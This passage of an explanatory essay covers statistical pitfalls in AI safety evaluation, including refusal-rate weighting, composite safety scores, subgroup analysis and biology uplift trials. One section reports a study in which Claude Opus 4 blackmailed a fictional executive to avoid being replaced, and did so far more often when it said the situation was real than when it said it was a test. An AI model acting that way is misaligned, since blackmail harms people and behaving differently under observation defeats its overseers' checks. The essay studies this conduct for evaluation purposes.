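| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Hate | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Average, equal weights | | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 28.9% | 19.8% |

Opus refuses more often in three of the four categories and has the better average when each category counts equally. Llama has a clearly better average when the categories are weighted by frequency, because 86% of the requests in these categories involve sexual content, and Llama refuses more of those.

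### Weighting harms by how serious they are

Counting all unrefused requests equally gives a request for an erotic story the same weight as one for help with an attack. Suppose instead that each unrefused request about self-harm, hate or violence is $k$ times as bad as one for sexual content. Per 1,000 queries, Llama has about 6.8 fewer unrefused requests for sexual content than Opus, and about 0.44 more of the other three kinds. The two models are equally good when $0.44k = 6.8$, so $k$ is about 15. If $k$ is larger than that, Opus is the better model again.

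Many people would think a factor of 15 too low for serious violence and too high for a rude joke about a group of people, and the categories include both. Testing cannot settle the factor, because it is a judgement about harm. Testers can publish the rates by category and state the factor at which the ranking changes, so that readers can apply their own judgement.

Yu and colleagues combine frequency and severity in a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. They measure severity on a four-level scale that clinicians use to decide how urgently a young person needs help, and give the levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They then multiply the result by estimates of how many teenagers use each product. For suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about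 14 times as large for Sol.

Sol's total burden is larger because ChatGPT has more users, but its burden per conversation is about a third lower. Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The total matters to a health agency deciding which company to approach first, because an improvement to Sol would reach more teenagers. A parent choosing between the two for a teenager needs the burden per conversation. The estimates rest on assumed rates of use, and Yu and colleagues stress that they have not measured any actual harm.

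Rare but severe cases can dominate average severity. Yu and colleagues estimate what a chatbot's copyright failures would cost a medium-sized platform each year. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the frequency of relevant requests, the chance of a lawsuit and the size of a typical court award, about $31,600, and arrive at roughly $10,000. But that award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median, and an expected cost requires the ordinary average. They place awards two standard deviations above the middle at about $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards follow a normal distribution, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost is well over $100,000 a year. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, but the same mistake in a severity score would make a system with rare but severe failures look much safer than it is.

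### One safety score from several benchmarks

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that makes the model reason in steps, review its own answers or divide a task into parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied how scaffolds affect safety by testing six models, each on its own and in three scaffolds. The four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful. Every model answered all 2,617 benchmark items in every setting, for a total of 62,808 results.

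Two of the scaffolds lowered the average share of safe answers by less than one point. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one more failure in every 14 questions. TruthfulQA, the misconceptions benchmark, makes up 31% of the items and its score fell by 19.5 points, so it accounts for about 6 of the 7.3 points. The score on the other three benchmarks combined fell by less than 2 points.

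Much of the fall occurred because map-reduce usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the model saw the parts. When Gringras kept the options in, 40% to 89% of the fall disappeared. Question format has a large effect even without a scaffold. On the bias benchmark, five models gave safe answers 83.0% of the time when they chose from a list and 99.2% when they answered the same questions in their own words. The differences between models also nearly vanished in the open-ended format.

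The results for sycophancy show how an average over models can hide large changes. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an informal account of the same study, reports that each scaffold improved the average score by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. A developer using Opus with map-reduce who relied on the average would have expected a small improvement, when the product would in fact have become much more sycophantic.

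Gringras also asked whether a model's average over the four benchmarks measures any general quality that could be called safety. The measure for this is a generalisability coefficient. In its simplest form it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}/n},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is how much models differ in their long-run averages over many such benchmarks, $\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}$ is how much their relative standing varies from one benchmark to another, and $n$ is the number of benchmarks. If $G$ is close to 1, a new set of benchmarks would rank the models in much the same order. If it is 0, the average is no help in predicting the new ranking.

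The estimate of $G$ was 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752. Gringras concludes that a composite safety score is too unreliable to guide deployment decisions, and the informal account calls separate reporting "a mathematical necessity", at least for these benchmarks. The conclusion about deployment is reasonable, but the interval is too wide to show that no general quality exists. If the true value were 0.752, the interaction variance would be about 1.3 times the variance between models, and using twelve benchmarks instead of four would raise $G$ to about 0.90. If the true value were 0, adding benchmarks would not raise it. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

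Reliability in this sense matters only to people who want to generalise. A company that cares about exactly these four problems, and knows how much each matters to it, can use an average of the four results weighted by its own priorities, but it cannot assume that the model with the best average will also do well on a fifth problem.

Gringras built the study's testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which received the highest safety scores. The main conclusions were the same when Gringras left Opus out, but small design choices could still have favoured it in the comparison between models.

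### How often rankings change between categories

The largest set of evidence on changing rankings comes from tests of ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions labeled by subject, skill and other features. In a test of 15 open-weight models on English questions, 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) changed order between science and the art and sports category. About half would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so the model that is better at science is usually better at art and sports too. Some of the 31 are probably pairs of nearly equal models that changed order by chance.

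Models with similar totals often differed more within categories. Among pairs whose overall accuracy was within 5 points, the median difference in the total was 1.24 points, while the median of the average absolute difference by subject was 4.70. Part of this gap is inevitable, because positive and negative differences cancel in the total, while the average by subject counts them all, including those due to chance. Differences within categories can still affect which model ranks first for a particular use. When the testers chose questions to match a legal chatbot that reasons and writes at length, the top two models changed places compared with a general mix of questions.

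A single number that tells readers whether they can trust a total would be convenient. HARMONY, which Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose, is an attempt at one. They first sort a benchmark's questions into groups that a model responds to in similar ways. They then calculate the model's accuracy $a_i$ in each group and give the group a mass

$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right),$$

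where $w_i$ is the group's share of the questions, $\mu$ is the overall accuracy and $b$ sets how quickly the mass shrinks as a group's accuracy moves away from the overall figure. HARMONY is the entropy of these masses, a measure of how evenly they are spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is high when many groups of similar size have accuracies near the total.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied HARMONY to 19 benchmarks and 36 models. When they removed some questions from overrepresented groups, scores hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Low HARMONY is therefore a sign that a benchmark's total depends heavily on its mix of questions.

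A benchmark can have a high HARMONY value even when its subgroup results differ widely. Suppose it has two groups of equal size, and a model gets 20% right in one and 80% in the other. Both scores are 30 points from the total of 50%, so the groups receive equal masses and HARMONY is 1, its highest possible value. Yet the total describes neither group, and changing the groups' proportions could move it anywhere between 20% and 80%. Readers who had the two subgroup results would easily see this problem.

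### Results split by what a model says about the test

Testers can also split a model's results by whether the model says it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

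The split cannot establish that the model behaved better because it believed it was being tested, or that the 55.1% shows what it would do in the real world. The researchers did not assign the belief. The model stated it and made its decision in the same run, and something else may have influenced both. For example, the model may have reasoned more carefully in some runs and so noticed both that the story was contrived and that blackmail was wrong. The two groups of runs would then differ even if the belief had no effect.

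A model's statement about whether its situation is real may also not match what it believes. A model can suspect a test without saying so, and one already inclined towards blackmail may be more likely to write that the situation is real. The runs labelled "real" would then include a disproportionate number that were going to end in blackmail anyway.

An experiment could do better by randomly varying the model's belief, for instance by making the story more or less realistic, and comparing all the runs in each condition, regardless of the model's output. But a detail that makes a story more realistic can also change how tempting or harmful blackmail seems. Researchers would therefore need several ways of varying the belief, and would have more reason to trust the result if they all changed the outcome in the same direction.

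The split still shows how the total can mislead. Suppose the two rates stay at 55.1% and 6.5%, but a new version of the model says it is in a test in 80% of runs instead of 20%. Its overall blackmail rate falls from 45% to 16%, entirely because it says this more often. Standardising the two versions to the same share of such runs would not solve the problem, because the model itself affects that share, just as it affects the length of conversations in the earlier example. The developer would still have good reason to check whether the new version behaves as well when nothing in its surroundings suggests a test.

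## Subgroups in randomised trials of AI assistance

In a randomised trial of AI assistance, researchers assign people at random to work with or without the AI. Able or experienced people are therefore equally likely to end up in either group, called an arm. If one arm does better, the cause is either the AI or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

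Random assignment also gives a fair comparison within a subgroup defined by traits people had before the trial, such as between biology students with and without the AI. It doesn't guarantee a fair comparison for subgroups that form during the trial. The people who used the AI most may also be the most motivated, so their success may not be due to the AI. And if the AI helps biology students more than history students, the trial can't show that studying biology is the reason, because nobody assigned degree subjects at random.

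Every subgroup is smaller than the full sample, so chance affects its result more. A trial can also be divided into dozens of subgroups, and researchers who have seen the data can pick the ones with the most striking results.

### Aspirin and star signs

The 1988 heart trial ISIS-2 is the standard warning about subgroups. It randomly assigned 17,187 patients with a suspected heart attack to a month of aspirin or a placebo. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign and pooled the signs with the worst results. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) gives the deaths within a month.

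| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin lowered the odds of death by 23% overall, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a million trials. But aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis, and seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns.

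We should expect results like these. If aspirin worked equally well for everyone and each of the twelve star signs had the same number of patients, each sign would have about a 7% chance of showing no benefit, so the chance that at least one would show none is more than 50%.

Multiple comparisons can also make a useless treatment look effective. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. If a treatment does nothing and researchers run twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. They can reduce that chance to about 5% by dividing the threshold by twelve, but this makes real effects harder to detect.

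A mistaken subgroup result about aspirin affected women's treatment. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a brief, stroke-like attack, but only 179 of its 585 patients were women. US regulators approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

### Testing whether an effect differs

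People often conclude that a treatment works in one subgroup and not in another because only the first result is statistically significant. Suppose a trial has 200 biologists and 200 historians, with half of each group using an AI system.

| | Success with AI | Success without AI | Gain | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.03 |
| Historians | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.15 |

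The trial provides almost no evidence that the AI helps biologists more than other participants, even though it may seem to help only biologists. The two groups' gains differ by 5 points, with a standard error of about 10 points. An interaction test of this difference gives a P value of about 0.6.

Interaction tests, which check whether an effect differs between subgroups, need large samples. When a trial is split into two equal subgroups, the estimated gain in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate. Subtracting one gain from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. A trial therefore needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between the subgroups as to detect an overall effect of the same size, and about sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large as the overall effect.

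The result can also depend on whether the test compares differences or ratios. In the earlier jailbreak example, the difference was the same for fraud and harassment prompts, but the ratio was not.

An interaction test can't correct for choosing subgroups after seeing the data. There are 66 ways to choose two star signs out of twelve, and the investigators chose Libra and Gemini, the two with the worst results. Comparing these two with the other ten gives a P value of about 0.02, assuming equal numbers of patients in each subgroup got aspirin and placebo. That P value doesn't account for how the signs were chosen, so it overstates the evidence that aspirin works differently for them.

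### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between believing each subgroup's own result and applying the total to everyone. It pulls each subgroup estimate towards the total, and pulls hardest on the least certain estimates:

$$\text{pooled estimate} = B \times \text{subgroup estimate} + (1-B) \times \text{total}, \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the subgroup estimate, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across subgroups.

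Suppose an AI system raises success by 10 points overall, and $\tau$ is 5 points. A few chemists gained 30 points, with a standard error of 15. For them $B$ is 25/250, or 0.1, so their pooled estimate is 12 points. A much larger group of engineers gained 16 points, with a standard error of 5. For them $B$ is 0.5, so their pooled estimate is 13 points. Pooling puts the engineers slightly ahead, although the chemists' raw gain was nearly twice as large.

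In medicine, Peto recommends relying mostly on the overall result, using its proportional reduction in risk as a rough guide for every subgroup. The absolute benefit can still vary greatly between subgroups, because halving a small risk saves fewer lives than halving a large one.

The method has two weaknesses. A trial with only a few subgroups gives a poor estimate of $\tau$, so the analyst's assumptions strongly influence how far the estimates move. If a small subgroup really is different, pooling will also hide much of the difference.

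### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease.

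Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to an arm with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Staff judged the results without knowing which arm each sample came from.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as their primary outcome. The counts for single tasks in the table are derived from the published differences and ratios. The P values come from one-sided tests, which test only whether the AI helped. Two-sided tests would roughly double the small P values.

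| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
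| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that partially pools the five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model, this ratio has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability of being above 1.

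### Three headlines from one dataset

A journalist could truthfully report that AI made no significant difference, that the AI arm did better on four of five tasks, or that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the trial's design does not support these claims equally.

The comparison on all three core tasks is the best protected against bias, because it includes every randomised participant and the researchers chose the outcome in advance. But it rests on only nine successes, so the effect could be anything from a fall of three quarters to a rise of more than two and a half times, and "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate in the internet arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

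The same result is much more informative as a difference in percentage points. The AI arm's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher, which rules out anything like the planned gain of 21.6 points. The trial supports the claim that, for these people, models and tasks, AI access did not make success at the core tasks common. Access may still have made a rare success twice as likely.

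"Better on four tasks out of five" is weak evidence that the AI helped. If the AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, the AI arm would lead on at least four of the five about 19% of the time. The tasks were not independent, since the same people did all of them and had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Of the participants who succeeded at cell culture, 26% in the AI arm and 21% in the internet arm went on to produce the virus. Much of the AI arm's lead in virus production may therefore have come from its higher success rate at cell culture.

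Cell culture has the strongest single result, and it looks stronger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that subgroup, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). However, attendance came after random assignment, and having an AI system may affect who keeps attending. Similar numbers in each arm attended fewer than 35 sessions (13 with AI and 12 without), but they may have been different kinds of people. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing four tasks as secondary outcomes, because they considered each task a measure of a separate skill. That is reasonable for a reader who cares only about cell culture, but not for one who picks the best result from the four tasks.

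The ratio of 1.42 uses the most data and is the best single guess about the average effect, but its interval includes 1, and the researchers chose the method after learning the completion rates. Pooling had a particularly large effect on the estimate for the three core tasks together. The other results moved it from below 1 (0.79 in the raw data) to above 1 (1.32 in the model). Readers who think AI helps more or less with the core tasks than with the others have reason to trust the 1.32 less.

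When numbers are small, it also helps to measure more frequent outcomes. Peto suggests looking at cancer recurrence as well as deaths, because more patients have a recurrence. Hong and colleagues similarly recorded how far each participant got, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A model that allows for this gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI users tended to get further.

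Hong and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of people benefited more from AI, but only for cell culture, because too few participants succeeded at the harder tasks. A higher score on a reasoning test was associated with success in the internet arm (odds ratio 1.95, P = 0.020), and the odds ratio in the AI arm was similar (1.84, P = 0.075). The trial gives no evidence that AI makes reasoning ability less important (interaction P = 0.90), even though the association was significant only in the internet arm. It also doesn't show that AI helps everyone equally, because the interval for the ratio between the two odds ratios runs from 0.39 to 2.27.

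The trial tested models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed, and its participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst case.

### Uplift ratios

Developers often describe the effect of AI assistance as "uplift". An uplift ratio is the success rate or average score of assisted people divided by that of a control group. If assistance raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, the ratio is 3 when the control group's rate is 10%, but only 1.4 when it is 50%. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 10 in the first case or 2 in the second.

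Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Anthropic described the trial in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It hired groups of 8 to 10 people through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic explains elsewhere that it compares AI with the internet because the internet is the most accessible alternative.

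The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, users of Sonnet 4 scored 42% and users of Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

With a control score of 25%, no model could have reached a ratio of 5, because a perfect score is only four times the control score. The card also gives an alternative danger threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was impossible too, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. Whether Opus 4 stayed below the lower threshold depended heavily on a small control group. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been about 2.9, above the threshold,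 with the same scores from Opus 4 users.

Although 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, Anthropic judged it too close to rule out danger and released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution. That was sensible with so few participants. The ratio compares scores, and a plan can score well and still fail. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. The 2.53 therefore can't be compared with the 1.42 from the laboratory trial, which concerns completed tasks.

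In its 2026 cards, Anthropic judges biological risk in other ways. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a difficult laboratory protocol and counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The 12 people who used the model averaged 4.3 failures, and the threshold for a notable capability was below 1.8. The trial still had a control group of six people, but the threshold was a fixed number of failures, not a ratio to the control result. This removes the ceiling, but the threshold itself no longer measures what the AI added, since expert users might do well without it.

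The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on expert ratings and a planning exercise about protecting crops. Anthropic reports that two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than three teams of general microbiologists, and that graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. All five teams had AI, so the exercise tests whether assisted generalists can match assisted specialists. With only five teams, the exercise could easily miss a large gap between the groups.

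That comparison fits Anthropic's changed threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. An uplift ratio is relevant to the old wording, but the new wording requires a comparison with experts, because a model could triple novices' success and still leave them far behind experts.

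### Guidelines for trials of AI assistance

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) sets out 33 guidelines, several of them about subgroups. The paper's reason for studying subgroups is that "mean effects can mask harm to subgroups". Under the guidelines, researchers should name their subgroups and outcomes before the trial, choose them for theoretical reasons, and keep these planned analyses separate from exploratory ones. They should also use interaction terms instead of separate significance tests within each subgroup.

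The guidelines also recommend measuring people's expertise and familiarity with AI before assigning them to arms. For trials with fewer than 500 people, they recommend then randomising within levels of these traits, so that each arm gets a similar mix. Hong and colleagues instead randomised within morning and afternoon sessions, for practical reasons, but prior experience was still similar in the two arms.

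The guidelines set a P value threshold of 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI, so the cell-culture results of 0.059 and 0.025 are at most suggestive. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, which is useful when researchers test many subgroups, but it requires more participants. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 150 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting their planned effect. A two-sided threshold of 0.005 would roughly double that number. Detecting a difference in effect of the same size between two equal subgroups would require four times as many again, or about 1,200 people, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

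Few organisations could afford such a trial. The guidelines allow for studies too small for subgroup analysis, but researchers should state this limitation explicitly. As the paper acknowledges, the guidelines have not been piloted or systematically reviewed by other researchers, so nobody knows yet whether following them improves studies. Peto would also be stricter about subgroup analyses planned in advance. He would put somewhat more trust in a single planned analysis with a predicted direction, but thinks a protocol that lists several can still give seriously wrong answers.

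### Rare and dangerous subgroups

Waiting for a statistically significant result can be the wrong policy when the harm is extreme. Suppose an AI system does nothing for most people, but raises the chance of completing a dangerous task from zero to 20% for the one in fifty with a certain background. A trial with 500 people in each arm would include about ten such people per arm. We would expect two of the ten with AI to succeed and none without it. If the AI made no difference, two successes among these 20 people would both fall in the AI arm about one time in four, so the result would be far from significant. The overall success rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, and partial pooling would shrink the subgroup's result towards that, even though two people had learned to do something that could cause extreme harm.

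This objection is right about decisions. A significance test limits how often researchers raise false alarms, but doesn't account for how bad a missed danger would be. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely has good reason to act, even though the evidence would not justify publishing the effect as established.

But chance easily creates alarming subgroups, as the star signs show, and a developer that restricted its model after every one would soon be restricting it for no reason. Precaution can also do harm. Doctors who believed a false subgroup result would have withheld aspirin from patients it could have saved, and biologists lose a useful tool if a developer blocks their questions.

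A better response to a suspicious subgroup is to test it directly. If researchers recruited 200 people with the background in question and gave half of them the AI, they would expect 20 successes with the AI and none without it. Chance alone would produce that split less than once in a million trials. This trial needs only a fifth as many people as the original because it excludes the unaffected majority, but researchers have to know which background matters.

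Anthropic tried another approach in a second trial of Mythos Preview. Ten biologists with PhD-level training used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. A single plan would have counted as a sign of notable capability if graders had judged it credible and substantially improved by the model, with results clearly beyond those of earlier models. No plan met that standard. This rule gives weight to rare successes, but a trial of ten people can easily miss them. If one in twenty such biologists could succeed with the model's help, a trial of ten would find no successes about 60% of the time.

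## How to report subgroup results together with the total

Readers can judge a total only if they can break it into subgroup results and recompute it with a different mix. The short table below gives the facts they need to do this for the earlier test, in which assistant A answered mostly easy prompts and assistant B mostly hard ones. Some details are invented to complete the table.

| What to state | Entry for the test of A and B |
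|---|---|
| What the testers counted | Answers that broke the safety policy. Two people judged each answer without knowing which assistant wrote it |
| The mix and the reason for it | A: 900 easy prompts and 100 hard. B: 100 easy and 900 hard. Two teams wrote the prompts separately and never agreed on a mix |
| Each subgroup's result, size and interval | In the next table |
| Planned splits | Easy and hard, defined before the test. The testers tried no other split |
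| The total with another defensible mix | Half easy and half hard |
| Reference population | Single English prompts like these, with one answer to each |

How the total can be used depends on the reason for the mix of prompts. A mix copied from real traffic supports a claim about average use, and an even mix is useful for comparing systems. Here the two teams used whatever prompts they had, so their totals suit neither purpose. With the entry on planned splits, readers can identify and discount patterns that the testers noticed only afterwards.

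### Two headlines for the same test

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 18 of 900: 2.0% (1.2% to 3.1%) | 1 of 100: 1.0% (0.03% to 5.4%) |
| Hard prompts | 20 of 100: 20.0% (12.7% to 29.2%) | 135 of 900: 15.0% (12.7% to 17.5%) |
| Total, mix as tested | 38 of 1,000: 3.8% (2.7% to 5.2%) | 136 of 1,000: 13.6% (11.5% to 15.9%) |
| Standardised rate, half easy and half hard | 11.0% (7.1% to 14.9%) | 8.0% (6.5% to 9.5%) |

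The headline "Assistant B is more than three times as likely as A to give an unsafe answer" would be misleading, even though it matches the totals, because the mix of subgroups explains the gap. Printing the intervals for the totals would make the headline more misleading. The intervals are far apart, so readers would correctly conclude that chance cannot explain the gap, but the intervals don't show that the mix does.

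An accurate headline would be "B gave unsafe answers less often than A on both easy and hard prompts, but the difference could be due to chance". B's rate is 5 points lower than A's on hard prompts (95% interval from 13 points lower to 3 points higher) and 3 points lower on the even mix (interval from 7 points lower to about 1 point higher).

The article should also say what the data do not show: "This test does not show how often either assistant gives unsafe answers in ordinary use, because we don't know what share of ordinary requests are hard." For trials of AI assistance, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a similar statement of where the findings should not be extrapolated.

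Because the mix was lopsided, many of the prompts added little to the comparison. If each assistant had answered 500 easy and 500 hard prompts with the same rates, the interval for the 3-point gap would have run from 0.5 to 5.5 points. That would have been reasonable evidence that B was safer on an even mix. Evaluators who want to compare systems should therefore set the mix before the test and, if they can, give every system the same prompts.

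An interval also needs a label saying whether it describes the fixed set of prompts or the larger population of similar ones. The usual formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, this formula is valid for the larger population but gives too wide an interval for the fixed set.

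A report should give both the number of prompts in a subgroup and the number of times the system answered each one. A thousand different prompts are more informative about how the system handles similar prompts than a hundred prompts with ten answers each. Repeated answers do show how consistent the system is on the same prompt. For example, the models that NIST analysed averaged about 83% on both a set of table-reading tasks and a set of logic tasks. On the table-reading tasks, they were more consistent between attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions.

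Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can work on a fixed set of tasks that an AI agent always fails, but not on failures that change unpredictably from run to run. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to distinguish these two kinds of failure. Two subgroups with the same unsafe-response rate could also differ in this way, with one producing unsafe responses to the same prompts every time and the other to different prompts in each run.

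### No unsafe answers in 30 prompts

Suppose the testers also gave B 30 prompts in Welsh, and none of its answers was unsafe. Writing this as "0%" suggests that B is perfectly safe in Welsh. If the true rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the probability of no unsafe answers is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%.$$

So even if B's true rate of unsafe answers to Welsh prompts were 9.5%, it would give no unsafe answers to 30 prompts about 5% of the time. With a true rate of 2%, this would happen more than half the time. The table entry should therefore read "0 of 30 (95% upper limit 9.5%)". This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval, like those for A and B above, would go up to 11.6%, so the report should state which kind it uses.

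When a test finds no unsafe answers, the one-sided limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. Testers need 299 prompts without an unsafe answer to get the limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1%. A system that gives no unsafe answers to AILuminate's 1,000 prompts for a hazard could still have a true rate of almost 0.3%, three times the maximum for the top grade.

The 9.5% limit is too low if the prompts are not independent or the judge misses unsafe answers. If the 30 prompts are three versions each of ten requests, and B's answers to the three versions of a request are always all safe or all unsafe, there are only ten independent observations and the limit is 26%. If the judge catches only half of the unsafe answers, as the AI judge did for one model in Japanese, the limit for 30 independent prompts is 19%.

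### What to add to a ratio

A report that gives a ratio should also give the baseline, such as the control group's score of 25% in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Publishing both scores, 25% and 63%, takes no more space than publishing the ratio of 2.5.

A likelihood ratio also needs at least one prior and a reference population. For the audit of robots and chatbots in the earlier example, a full statement would be:

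"Among the systems we studied, 80% of those that met the standard passed the audit, as did 20% of those that did not meet it. A system that meets the standard is therefore four times as likely to pass as one that does not. If the probability that a system meets the standard was 10% before the audit, a pass raises it to 31%. If it was 80%, a pass raises it to 94%. We have not measured these pass rates for any other kind of system."

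For a composite claim such as "safe", the statement should also give the probability of the evidence under each way the claim can be true, and the weights used to combine those probabilities. If someone calculated a ratio from an averaged posterior, readers also need the prior, because the ratio can change with it. In the Digital Consciousness Model, the ratio for humans was 28 with a prior of 1/6 but 19 with a prior of 1/2.

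### Wording claims about classes

A writer can avoid most mistakes about classes by naming the subclass, then saying separately whether the claim about the whole class became more probable, became less probable or was not tested. The table applies this to examples from earlier sections.

| Evidence | Misleading wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| A company's language models pass every test, and nobody tests its robots | "Tests support the safety of our AI" | "Our language models passed every test. We have not tested our robots." |
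| A system of unknown kind politely refuses a harmful request | "The refusal is evidence that the system is safe" | "The refusal makes it more likely that this is a safe language model (from 20% to 43%), but less likely that this system is safe (from 60% to 52%)." |
| Language models pass, and a delivery robot injures someone | "AI has proved unsafe" | "Not every AI system is safe, because a delivery robot injured someone. The language models we tested had no failures." |
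| Evidence counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024 | "AI is probably not conscious" | "The evidence is against consciousness in 2024 language models. The study did not assess AI systems as a class." |

A report should label the parts of a class that nobody examined as "untested", because testing one part can make a claim about the whole class more probable without providing any information about the rest.

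Writers should not infer a claim about the total from a claim about a subgroup, or the reverse. The main exception is a claim that every system is safe, which a single failure in any subgroup refutes. If the claim is about an average, readers can conclude little from a failure in one subgroup until they know what share of the total that subgroup makes up.

### What the standards ask for

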